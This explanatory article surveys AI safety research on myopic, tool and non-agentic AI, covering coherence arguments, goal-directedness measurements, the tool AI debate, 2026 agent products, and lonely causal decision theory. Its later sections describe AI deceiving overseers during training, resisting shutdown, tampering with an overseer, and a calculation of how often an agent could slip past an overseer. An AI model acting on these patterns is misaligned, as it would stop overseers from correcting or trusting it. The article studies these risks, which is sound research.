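# Can Myopic or Non-Agentic AI Avoid Dangerous Long-Term Goals?

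## Why capable AI might pursue long-term goals, and why some doubt it

Myopic AI and non-agentic AI are proposed types of AI that would do useful work without pursuing long-term goals. A myopic system chooses each action for its immediate or near-term results and gives no weight to later ones. A non-agentic system answers questions or makes predictions and leaves action to people. Both proposals come from AI safety research and respond to the fear that a capable system with a long-term goal would resist being corrected or switched off, because that would interfere with its goal.

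Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system chooses its actions for the outcomes they bring about. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts describes it as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". A chess program works towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, so it is strongly goal-directed inside the game but not at all outside it. An instrumental subgoal is something useful for almost any final goal, such as gaining resources or not being switched off. A system assigned to cure a disease and one assigned to sell shoes could both use more money and running time, so the fear of dangerous AI goals does not depend on anyone giving an AI a sinister aim.

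An agent here is an AI system that takes actions in the world to complete a task without a human approving each one. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. The overseer is the person or system that judges the agent's actions during training. When reward arrives only at the end of a long task, training favours early actions that set up later gains, and the overseer might have vetoed some of those actions after a closer look.

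"Long horizon" can mean the length of a task, in hours or steps, or how far ahead the system's own preferences reach, and people confuse the two. Either can be long without the other. A translator could work through a nine-hundred-page novel while caring only about the current page, and someone planting an oak for her grandchildren might need only ten minutes. The feared behaviour requires far-reaching preferences, because a system indifferent to everything after the next minute has no reason to spend that minute securing its future. Customers, however, mostly want long tasks done, and developers of myopic designs are betting that they can supply those without far-reaching preferences.

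### The coherence argument

For years a standard reason to expect goals in advanced AI came from decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. An expected utility maximizer gives every outcome a number, its utility. For each possible action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by the outcome's probability under that action and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers why anyone should expect an AI to reason this way, beginning with the trouble that circular preferences cause.

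Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* formally defines an agent's preferences as cyclical if, for some sequence of objects, the agent strictly prefers each object to the one before it and also strictly prefers the first to the last: x₁ ≺ x₂ ≺ … ≺ xₙ ≺ x₁. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and each switch to a preferred object is worth more than a dollar to it. The agent starts with A and 100 dollars.

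- A trader offers B in exchange for A and 1 dollar. The agent accepts and has 99 dollars.
- The trader offers C for B and 1 dollar. The agent accepts and has 98 dollars.
- The trader offers A for C and 1 dollar. The agent accepts and has 97 dollars.

It now holds the object it started with and is 3 dollars poorer. After 33 rounds it has 1 dollar left. Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, refusing to trade) would have left it better off by its own standards and worse off in no respect. An agent that foresees the whole series of trades can avoid this simple version, but Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes other versions that also exploit agents with foresight.

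The argument then has three steps. Any agent that cannot be described as an expected utility maximizer is liable to follow dominated strategies. A sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies, or at least none that humans could spot. So humans should expect it to look like an expected utility maximizer. Writers usually add that such a maximizer will have goals, and with them the instrumental subgoals of gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

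Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts the three steps for the sake of argument but rejects the addition. His *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. To see this, let h be the history of the world so far and a an action, and set U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The system then collects 1 unit of utility at every step, and any system that behaves differently collects less. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. An agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter "A" likewise maximizes a utility function that rewards those choices. No trader can exploit either of them, yet neither has goals in any ordinary sense.

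Shah argues that a twitching robot could even be intelligent if it contained an accurate model of the world that had no influence on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a thing, but that conclusion depends on what builders want, not on the theorems. He also notes that the best-known account of instrumental subgoals, Stephen Omohundro's, assumes that an AI has goals and so cannot be used to prove that it does. Shah concedes that a system that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function would probably be goal-directed, since a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

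*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, grants that his argument is technically sound but objects that he has missed a connection. If treating a system as a utility maximizer helps an observer predict it, the system will also seem goal-directed to that observer. Treating the twitching robot this way doesn't help predict it, because its utility function is only a list of its twitches. Grace took a middle position in 2021, arguing that coherence arguments do not guarantee goal-directed behaviour but do imply a force towards it. After this exchange, the original argument supports only the claim that there is pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, and how strong that pressure is remains an empirical question.

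The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step, the claim that any agent other than an expected utility maximizer is open to exploitation. He reviewed the theorems cited for this claim and found that none establishes it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but their theorem does not cover dominated strategies. The complete class theorem covers them but assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

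Completeness is the axiom that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album who prefers neither. She may still prefer neither if a dollar is added to the egg, whereas if she were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. A money pump could exploit it with two trades. She gives up the egg and the dollar for the album, then gives up the album for the egg alone, and has lost a dollar. But her preferences don't require her to accept the second trade. She can avoid the loss by never taking an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down, and following this rule never requires her to act against a preference.

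Gustafsson disputes this escape in *Money-Pump Arguments*, which argues against such "resolute" agents, who make a plan and stick to it even when their later preferences would permit a departure. Thornley answers that it hardly matters whether philosophers would call a resolute machine irrational, so long as engineers can build one. That seems right as a forecast about machines, but it does not follow that machines will have preferential gaps by default. In the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, where the agent can always tell what state it is in, at least one best policy always makes the same choice in the same state, so training need not leave any gaps. Thornley proposes changing the training so that an agent ends up with no preference between being shut down early and late.

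### The argument from long tasks

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares have another argument, which doesn't rely on a theorem. Difficult real-world projects run into surprises, and a system that changed its target after each one would rarely reach its original target. So a system that reliably completes long and novel projects must be good at getting round obstacles and returning to the pursuit of the same outcome. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, calls this pattern wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about what goes on inside the machine. Borrowing an image from Yudkowsky, he writes that people might start to say a blender wanted apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

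Soares argued that language models' apparent lack of desires and their weakness at long projects were more or less the same fact, and that both would change together. He was replying to readers who found the apparent lack of desires reassuring. He also claimed, with less support, that a system might steer towards a different target from the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends who admired them, and invented birth control. A system that is very good at removing obstacles and has slightly wrong targets would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

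Yudkowsky extends the point to systems that only write plans for people to carry out. He holds that if a plan is powerful enough to change the world and the people following it cannot understand it, the search that produced it is dangerous whether or not the system can act directly. Shah agrees that this kind of planning is the frightening part. He expects AI to develop it gradually, through rules of thumb that become steadily less shallow, and he reads Yudkowsky as expecting a sharper break between rules of thumb and real planning. Shah expects a long period in which systems are useful and people can still tell when a plan is bad.

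Soares offers no experiment, and he says the point is vague and feels to him almost like a tautology. His argument is weakest where the two senses of "long horizon" differ. Critics replied that a language model could suggest a good next step after each new obstacle, taking into account all the obstacles so far, without ever caring how the project turns out. One compared it to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting him. The employee and manager together steer towards a distant outcome, and so do the model and the software that keeps prompting it. In Soares's sense, the model and software together want something. But the model itself may have no preferences about anything beyond its current answer, and people can read and change the instructions that supply the long-range steering. Defenders of Soares said that such an arrangement would be safe and would still count as wanting.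 If so, his conclusion about shutdown needs the further premise that training will put the long-range steering inside the model, where nobody can easily read or change it.

Grace returned to the subject in 2022 with a set of counterarguments to the case for AI catastrophe, three of which concern goal-directedness. She observed that the word covers several different things. This objection seriously weakens Soares's argument. A thermostat steers towards an outcome despite obstacles, since it brings a room back to 20 degrees in any weather, but it does not resist being disconnected. Soares can answer that a thermostat handles only one kind of obstacle, while a system that removed obstacles in general would also treat disconnection as one. That is a fair reply for a system whose target extends past its assigned task, but it does not show that success at the task requires such a target.

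Grace also argued that weakly goal-directed systems may be good enough for the economy. That depends on the work. Where people can divide a job into steps and check each one, a system with little drive of its own will often be enough, and Soares's argument barely applies. It applies more where surprises come faster than people can check, because the system then has to get back on course by itself. Commercial incentives favour the second kind of work. A reviewer writing beneath Soares's essay noted that safety researchers treat the sentence "language models don't seem to be trying hard to accomplish long-horizon goals" as good news, while investors treat it as a problem to fix. The reviewer also listed alternatives that Soares had not discussed, including keeping humans in the loop and an AI that wants to finish the task but wants more strongly to act with integrity.

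Her remaining doubt was that the pressure towards strong goal-directedness may be too slight to produce a dangerous level of it. This objection looks strong against the coherence argument, since Thornley's agents avoid exploitation without giving anything up and so are under no pressure to change. It is weaker against Soares's argument, because the pressure he describes comes from developers selecting whatever finishes the job, and it grows as the jobs get longer.

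### Measurements in language models

Since 2025 several groups have tried to measure how goal-directed language models are. The obvious method, counting how often a model reaches its goal, confuses motivation with skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

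goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model uses its full capability, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The team, which included Shah, gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10 percent as often as it liked. To estimate each model's capability, the researchers tested the component skills separately, such as estimating the height of a single block, and then simulated 10,000 attempts by an agent that used those skills in full. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres, so if a model's measuring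 skill would let it average 17 and its towers average 16, it scores 0.5.

No model was fully goal-directed on the tower task or on a longer task that combined measuring, planning and building. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with scores not statistically distinguishable from a full score. All eight models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a lasting trait of each model.

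These results favour Grace, because useful models put somewhat less than full effort into their goals, but the evidence is modest. The researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024. They left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because these kept inventing the environment's replies. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model with some other goal of its own would look unmotivated. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines an agent's behaviour and also tests whether information about the goal can be read from its internal activations. The agent performed well when the researchers altered its environment without making the task harder, and when the task involved instrumental goals, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals could sway it.

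*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines whether models fail in the same way each time. The researchers split error into bias and variance (error = bias² + variance). Bias is the consistent part, as when a model picks the same wrong answer on every attempt, and variance is the scatter between attempts. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 to 1. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, with at least 30 attempts at each item.

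Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding, by their account, was that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. To check whether this was only because hard questions take longer reasoning, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again less consistent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, where the results were noisy. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

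Critics thought this went too far. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by the forum writer RobertM, points out that a nearly perfect model whose rare mistakes were random would score close to 1, but that score would not show that it couldn't pursue a goal. He also reads most of the experiments as showing that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments do not settle the conclusion drawn from them. A reply from the study's side accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more exact name for the quantity and that some of the writing had overstated what follows for superintelligence.

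The study is weaker evidence against Soares's view than it first appears. He claimed that success at long tasks and steady steering toward an outcome go together, so he would expect models that fail at long tasks to act inconsistently on them. Developers can also reduce this inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, though an agent acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again. Their own concern is bias, the consistent part of the error, which they expect to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. The case for myopic and non-agentic designs depends on how far ahead a model's preferences reach, which neither this study nor the block-stacking one measured.

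### Designs that would avoid the problem

Tool AI reports information or plans and leaves every action to people. AI services divide work among many systems with narrow, bounded tasks, so no system pursues the whole task. Myopic agents do act, but they consider only the near-term results of each action or an overseer's immediate judgment of it. Pure predictors estimate what is true or what will happen, without aiming to bring about any outcome. Each design raises three questions: whether it stays as its builders intended under further training and use, whether anyone can check that it has, and whether it can compete with ordinary agents for the work people want done.

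## The tool AI debate and what companies built

The public dispute over tool AI began in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) to donors. He criticized its staff for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky thought an AI far more intelligent than people could work the same way.

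Karnofsky had written the idea out as a short program a year earlier, in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A simplified form of the program in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is:

```
for each action a in the list of actions:
    outcome = predict(a, data)
    score   = utility(outcome)
keep the action with the highest score
report it
```

The data and the list of actions stay fixed while the program runs. The program finds the action a that maximizes U(f(a, D)), where f predicts the outcome of a from the data D, and U scores that outcome for the user's purpose. Suppose the user wants to reach an airport and three routes would take 35, 42 and 51 minutes. The program picks the 35-minute route and shows it on a map. If a developer changes "report" to "execute" and connects the program to a car, the program will use the same calculation to drive the user to the airport.

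Karnofsky found this reassuring because developers who can separate the calculation from the final step can always choose the version that only reports the result. He believed that nearly all existing software allowed this separation. Neither step instructs the program to maximize anything in the world, so he considered it a category error to say the program wants the user to take its advice.

Tallinn drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that a powerful tool would be unstable because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best action and carried out the answer. In his example, the program queried the tool for which data to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. When asked whether such an extension would be trivial to build, Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." He worried more about a person using the tool to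 seize power. In 2012 he added that anyone reckless enough to release an agent for gain would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals, so he saw security measures against such people as the remedy.

The two men largely agreed about the program. Whether it is a tool or an agent depends on a line of code that any later user with access can change, so building it as a tool does not determine how people will use it.

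### Trouble in the "report" step

In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that reporting a plan is harder than it sounds. A route can simply be shown on a map, but a plan that no human could have found needs an explanation, and the system has to choose one from many possible explanations. To choose, it needs a model of the reader and a standard for a good explanation, and either can be wrong.

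He borrowed a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that he will certainly die of it soon, and the patient kills himself. The disease is gone, the cure cost nothing and the forecast was accurate. This can happen if the system is judged on the accuracy of its forecasts, regardless of how the patient fares. If it is judged on the patient's outcome instead, it may tell him something false because believing it would lead him to a better result.

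Yudkowsky's other worry was that people could not check the advice. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a move, the full reason was a search through billions of positions. A future system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm by reasoning that the protein would fold as promised. But people can often test a result without following the reasoning behind it, for example by making the protein in a laboratory and trying it on cells. The worry is stronger for plans that people can try only once, such as a change to a country's defences.

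Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, added a different argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal using the resources she controls. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else she has. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to run the AI as an agent with that goal. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could turn the AI into an agent as a side effect of a complicated scheme.

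Readers objected that Google Maps does not give directions to one town when asked the way to another, and that an instruction to make a million paperclips and then stop rules out an agent that never stops. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop limits what the tool does, but not what the plan contains. Whether his argument applies depends on which actions Karnofsky's program considers. Google Maps cannot recommend its own promotion because it considers only routes. A planner that considers anything a company might do could recommend its own promotion, though a person would still have to accept the plan.

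Karnofsky later found the distinction between tools and agents less reassuring. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled once guessing that it might explain why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the risks. After getting to know the field, he concluded that no academic discipline had the relevant expertise, so the experts' apparent lack of concern was weak evidence of safety.

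### Two reasons to expect agents to win

Yudkowsky had also pointed out that most software acts without user approval. A car, for example, applies its stability control without suggesting it to the driver first. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a fuller case based on two separate claims, one about money and one about intelligence.

The economic claim is that people slow machines down. Gwern used Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If human approval takes a share h of the total time and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

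1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

When approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. Approval also takes up a larger share of the time as the machine gets faster. If a ten-hour job includes one hour of approval and the machine's nine hours shrink to 54 minutes, the job takes 1.9 hours and approval accounts for more than half of it. A business then has a strong reason to drop the approval, even if the unsupervised machine makes somewhat more mistakes.

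People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among moves that programs suggested, and from about 2007, by Gwern's account, human errors increasingly decided games, some as simple as a misclick. Gwern accepted that law and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change, but expected the pressure for it to remain.

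The intelligence claim is that a system learns better when it can choose its own data, computation and experiments. Suppose a program must find a cut-off between 0 and 1, and each example tells it whether a given number is above or below the cut-off. If the numbers are drawn at random, the program needs on the order of 1/ε examples to get within ε of the cut-off. If it picks each number itself, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs only about log₂(1/ε) examples. For ε = 0.001, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand.

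Computation works similarly, since a network that can spend longer on hard inputs wastes less time on easy ones. For experiments, Gwern's main example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that weren't in the records. Gwern added that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough training it should perform at least as well as any tool.

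The second claim uses "agent" very broadly. A network that selects its next training image, or processes a blurred corner of a photograph a second time, improves its learning, but it is not acting in the world in the way that worries safety researchers. A laboratory could let a program choose its own training examples and still sell a product that only answers questions. The economic claim does not have this weakness, because it concerns the approval step.

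Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepted that agents would be useful and that companies would build them, but he disagreed about where their intelligence would come from. He argued that with a large computing budget, it is hard to beat training a model to predict a fixed collection of data. He described GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift" consisting of a text predictor, which had used 99.9 percent of the training computation, and a light adapter that made it a helpful chatbot. On this view, a large predictor without goals could supply most of the intelligence for many products, whether or not they were agents.

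### Intelligence as a set of services

The kind of tool Karnofsky described would still be a single system with very broad abilities. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed spreading those abilities across many systems, a model he called Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources, and one service develops new ones. The collection as a whole is then generally intelligent and can produce a system for any task that people bring to it.

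Translation was his main example. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but each job starts with one text and ends with another. Training for speed as well as quality would push the system to spend its computation on the text it is translating. This broad knowledge would not by itself give the translator a reason to change the world.

Drexler treated AI's improvement of AI in the same way. One service might search for better training methods and another might test the results, with no system rewriting itself. Agents would be one class of product among many, and he saw little extra value in a single agent able to do everything. In response to Yudkowsky's worry about advice, he suggested that developers could train an adviser on how well its suggestions would work if the client took them, and give it no credit for persuading the client to accept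 them.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, replied in *Comments on CAIS* that more powerful services would be harder to keep safe, while weaker ones would have more trouble competing, in combination, with a single agent. He also argued that many tasks do not divide neatly. To write his reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work.

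Someone or something also has to coordinate the services. Ngo suspected that a coordinator able to handle any new task would need broad knowledge and long training episodes, which would make it much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. He described a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategy or another's execution of it. The company would have little reason to keep her, and its owners might give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

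Drexler reviewed his predictions after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. He thought his overall picture had held up well but admitted that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Instead, one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complex. He now thought that general agents were easier to build than he had supposed and that people would likely build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that they were worth more than teams of task-focused systems.

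### The record up to December 2026

For about two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the best-known AI products mostly worked as tools. They answered in text, and a person decided what to do next. Then companies began training reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewarded outcomes. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed training method in January 2025.

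DeepSeek began with a model that had learned to predict text. For its R1-Zero model, it had the system attempt each problem several times and used simple rules to check the final answers. The training algorithm compared each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards.

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every step of the right attempts more likely, including early steps that helped only at the end. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent without human-written reasoning to copy.

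This result supports Gwern's claim that systems gain ability by trying things and learning from the results. It also supports part of Barak's reply, since the process started from a text predictor. His figure of 99.9 percent now looks less accurate. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 by reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. R1-Zero's reward horizon was a single answer, since its rewards depended on steps far apart within the answer but not on anything that happened afterward.

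Programming was one of the first jobs that companies gave to agents on a large scale. According to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that its model Claude now writes 90 percent of its code. According to the filing, code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, though more code does not mean proportionately more useful work. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that Anthropic also estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the work on its next models. The company based that estimate on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work.

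Agents for consumers arrived in the second half of 2026. OpenAI announced its Dots agents in September, and *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that each one gets its own computer in the cloud. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20, after reducing the large amount of computing the agents needed. Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by 21 October, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

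Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that the company's agent, Muse, would earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, as Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*.

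Gwern's economic forecast has held up well. Companies are spending heavily on AI that acts without waiting for human approval, and millions of people have at least tried it, though the number of accounts doesn't measure how many people still use Muse or how much they let it do. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to run mostly as a tool, which describes the early chatbots better than the products of 2026.

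Drexler's predictions have been partly right. OpenAI now sends different Dots tasks to different models, some much cheaper than others, which resembles his picture of services working together. But those models are general-purpose, and companies now compete to sell agents as a main product.

Some AI products still require human approval for certain actions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier. It checks the shop's price-match policy by itself but starts a refund request only after the user approves. Karnofsky treated "report" and "execute" as two kinds of program, whereas a Dot can switch between them from one action to the next. If users grow tired of approving small refunds, OpenAI can let Dots request them without approval, and it doesn't need to build a new model to do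 so.

None of this shows that the agents have long-term goals of their own. OpenAI advertises Dots that take on "ongoing responsibilities", such as watching for a suitable apartment, which could take months. The software could sustain that search by storing the user's request and giving it to the model each morning, even if the model had no goal beyond checking that day's listings. If MIRI's argument from long tasks is right, models that succeed at such work will also develop goal-like persistence. Sales figures cannot test this, because a customer gets the same apartment whether the persistence comes from the model or from a stored instruction.

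### The case for rules

If customers prefer agents, a company that sells only tools may lose business even when tools are safer. Anthropic's filing suggests that this competitive pressure is strong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. By his reading, the company will not slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too. Any design that gives up performance for safety, as the myopic training method MONA sometimes does, would face the same pressure.

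Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made the policy case for tool AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He says the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence. A system strong in only one or two of these can still be a very useful tool. A protein-folding program, for instance, is highly capable but narrow, and it does nothing until someone gives it a protein. Aguirre argues that companies pursue all three together because replacing workers promises more money than helping them. He and the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, therefore want governments to steer development towards tools.

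He proposes legal limits on the computation used to train and run the largest models, along with strict liability for systems that combine all three properties. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for harm even if nobody can prove it was careless. This addresses a gap in companies' incentives. A company that sells a shopping agent already has reason to prevent mistaken purchases, since angry customers leave, but it has much less reason to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm strangers. In the worst cases, no company could afford to pay for the damage.

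Tallinn's point about the master program makes such rules hard to write. A law that allowed powerful planners but banned agents would have to stop anyone with access to a planner from turning it into an agent with a few lines of code. Limits on computation avoid this problem because they apply before anyone decides how to use the model. But they would also apply to large systems that only make predictions, including Scientist AI, a proposed design meant to be safe because it has no goals. Regulators would have to either exempt such systems, which someone might then convert into agents, or restrict the tools that the policy is supposed to encourage.

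## Formal designs for AI with no stake in the future

Some researchers have tried to define mathematically a kind of AI that would have no reason to steer the future, so that its safety would depend less on rules about who may use it and how. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger looked for a property that developers could find by inspecting a model's internal workings. He asked which property would be easiest to train and verify, provided that every capable model with the property was safe. Tests alone cannot rule out a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, since it might behave well on every input developers try. Inspecting its internal workings could rule this out if developers knew what to look for.

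Deception is hard to look for because nobody has defined it precisely enough to catch every trick, and some tricks are easier to carry out than to detect. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), which Hubinger wrote with Adam Shimi, gives the example of an AI painter that copies an obscure picture more easily than people could find the original. But deception usually requires planning ahead. A model that hides a flaw during training gives something up now in order to do something else later. A model that never plans ahead has no reason to hide the flaw, and a lack of planning may be easier to specify and check than a lack of deception. Ruling out planning also rules out some useful behaviour, which Hubinger was willing to give up. Whether developers could produce such a model by rewarding only short-term results is a separate dispute.

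### Why ignoring future reward is not enough

The obvious definition of a myopic agent is one that gives future reward zero weight, but such an agent may still give up reward now to avoid a later loss. Suppose that in each round of a game, pressing a button gives that round's agent 1 point and takes 10 points from the next round's agent. The agent may reason that the previous round's agent was running the same program and so made the same choice. If they all press, each gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if none press, each gets 0. So the agent refrains, even though it cares only about its own round. Decision theorists call this reasoning superrationality. A model could use it to justify behaving well in training for the sake of a later opportunity.

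Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after round 1,000, and the agent assigns probability p to being in one of those rounds. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10p to it, which is negative if p is above 10 percent. A model that can't tell whether it is in training or in use faces a similar calculation.

Limiting an agent's horizon also does not determine its goal. An agent that wants approval in the next minute might tamper with the overseer's brain if it could do so in that time. An agent whose immediate goal is to score well in training will behave well there for reasons that may not apply later. No one knows how to choose a horizon that is long enough for the agent to be useful but too short to leave room for deception.

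### Lonely causal decision theory

Shimi and Hubinger proposed limiting what the agent counts as an effect of its actions, instead of how far ahead it looks. They started from causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent chooses the action with the best expected effects. Their version, lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), works in four steps.

1. The agent draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and labels every point where some agent makes a decision.
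2. It follows each path from its current decision to any other decision, including its own later ones, and cuts the last arrow on the path.
3. Each cut leaves a later decision without one of its causes. The agent fills the gap with a fixed prior, a probability distribution over its own choices that does not change with the choice it is considering.
4. It works out the expected utility of each action in the altered graph and takes the best one.

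The agent makes these cuts only when it is making a decision. The rest of the time, it can learn and keep an accurate model of how people react to it.

One of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems is repeated imitation. An agent plays three rounds, and in each it tries to match a human's choice between two actions. In the first two rounds, it knows what the human will choose, and each match earns a reward of 1. A match in the last round earns a reward of 10. If the agent failed to match the human in both earlier rounds, the human copies the agent in the last round. Otherwise, the human chooses at random.

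An agent that matches whenever it can has an expected total of 1 + 1 + ½ × 10 = 7, while one that deliberately misses the first two times gets 0 + 0 + 10 = 10. Causal decision theory (CDT) therefore recommends missing early, because doing so makes the human easier to predict later.

LCDT removes the arrows from the early choices to the human's last choice. Suppose the fixed prior gives a 20 percent chance of two early misses. The agent then calculates that the last round is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, whatever it does now. A match in round one adds 1 point and a miss adds nothing, so the agent matches, and it does the same in round two. It averages 7 points instead of 10, and the designers accept this 3-point loss to get an honest imitator.

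In another test, the agent doesn't know whether it is in training under an overseer or already deployed. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run. Cooperating in training earns nothing but lets the agent continue to deployment, where defecting earns 4. With one training stage and one deployment stage, an agent that defects with probability q at each earns q + 4q(1 − q) on average. This is highest at q = 5/8, so the best policy gets the agent past the overseer three times in eight. LCDT ignores the causal link from the agent's decision to the overseer, so only the deployment payoff affects the calculation and the agent always defects. Shimi and Hubinger wanted this result because an agent that always defects also does so in training, where developers can see it. LCDT is meant to expose bad behaviour, which developers still have to correct.

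LCDT also removes the incentive for an agent to rewrite itself, because in the altered graph a change to the agent's program has no effect on its later decisions.

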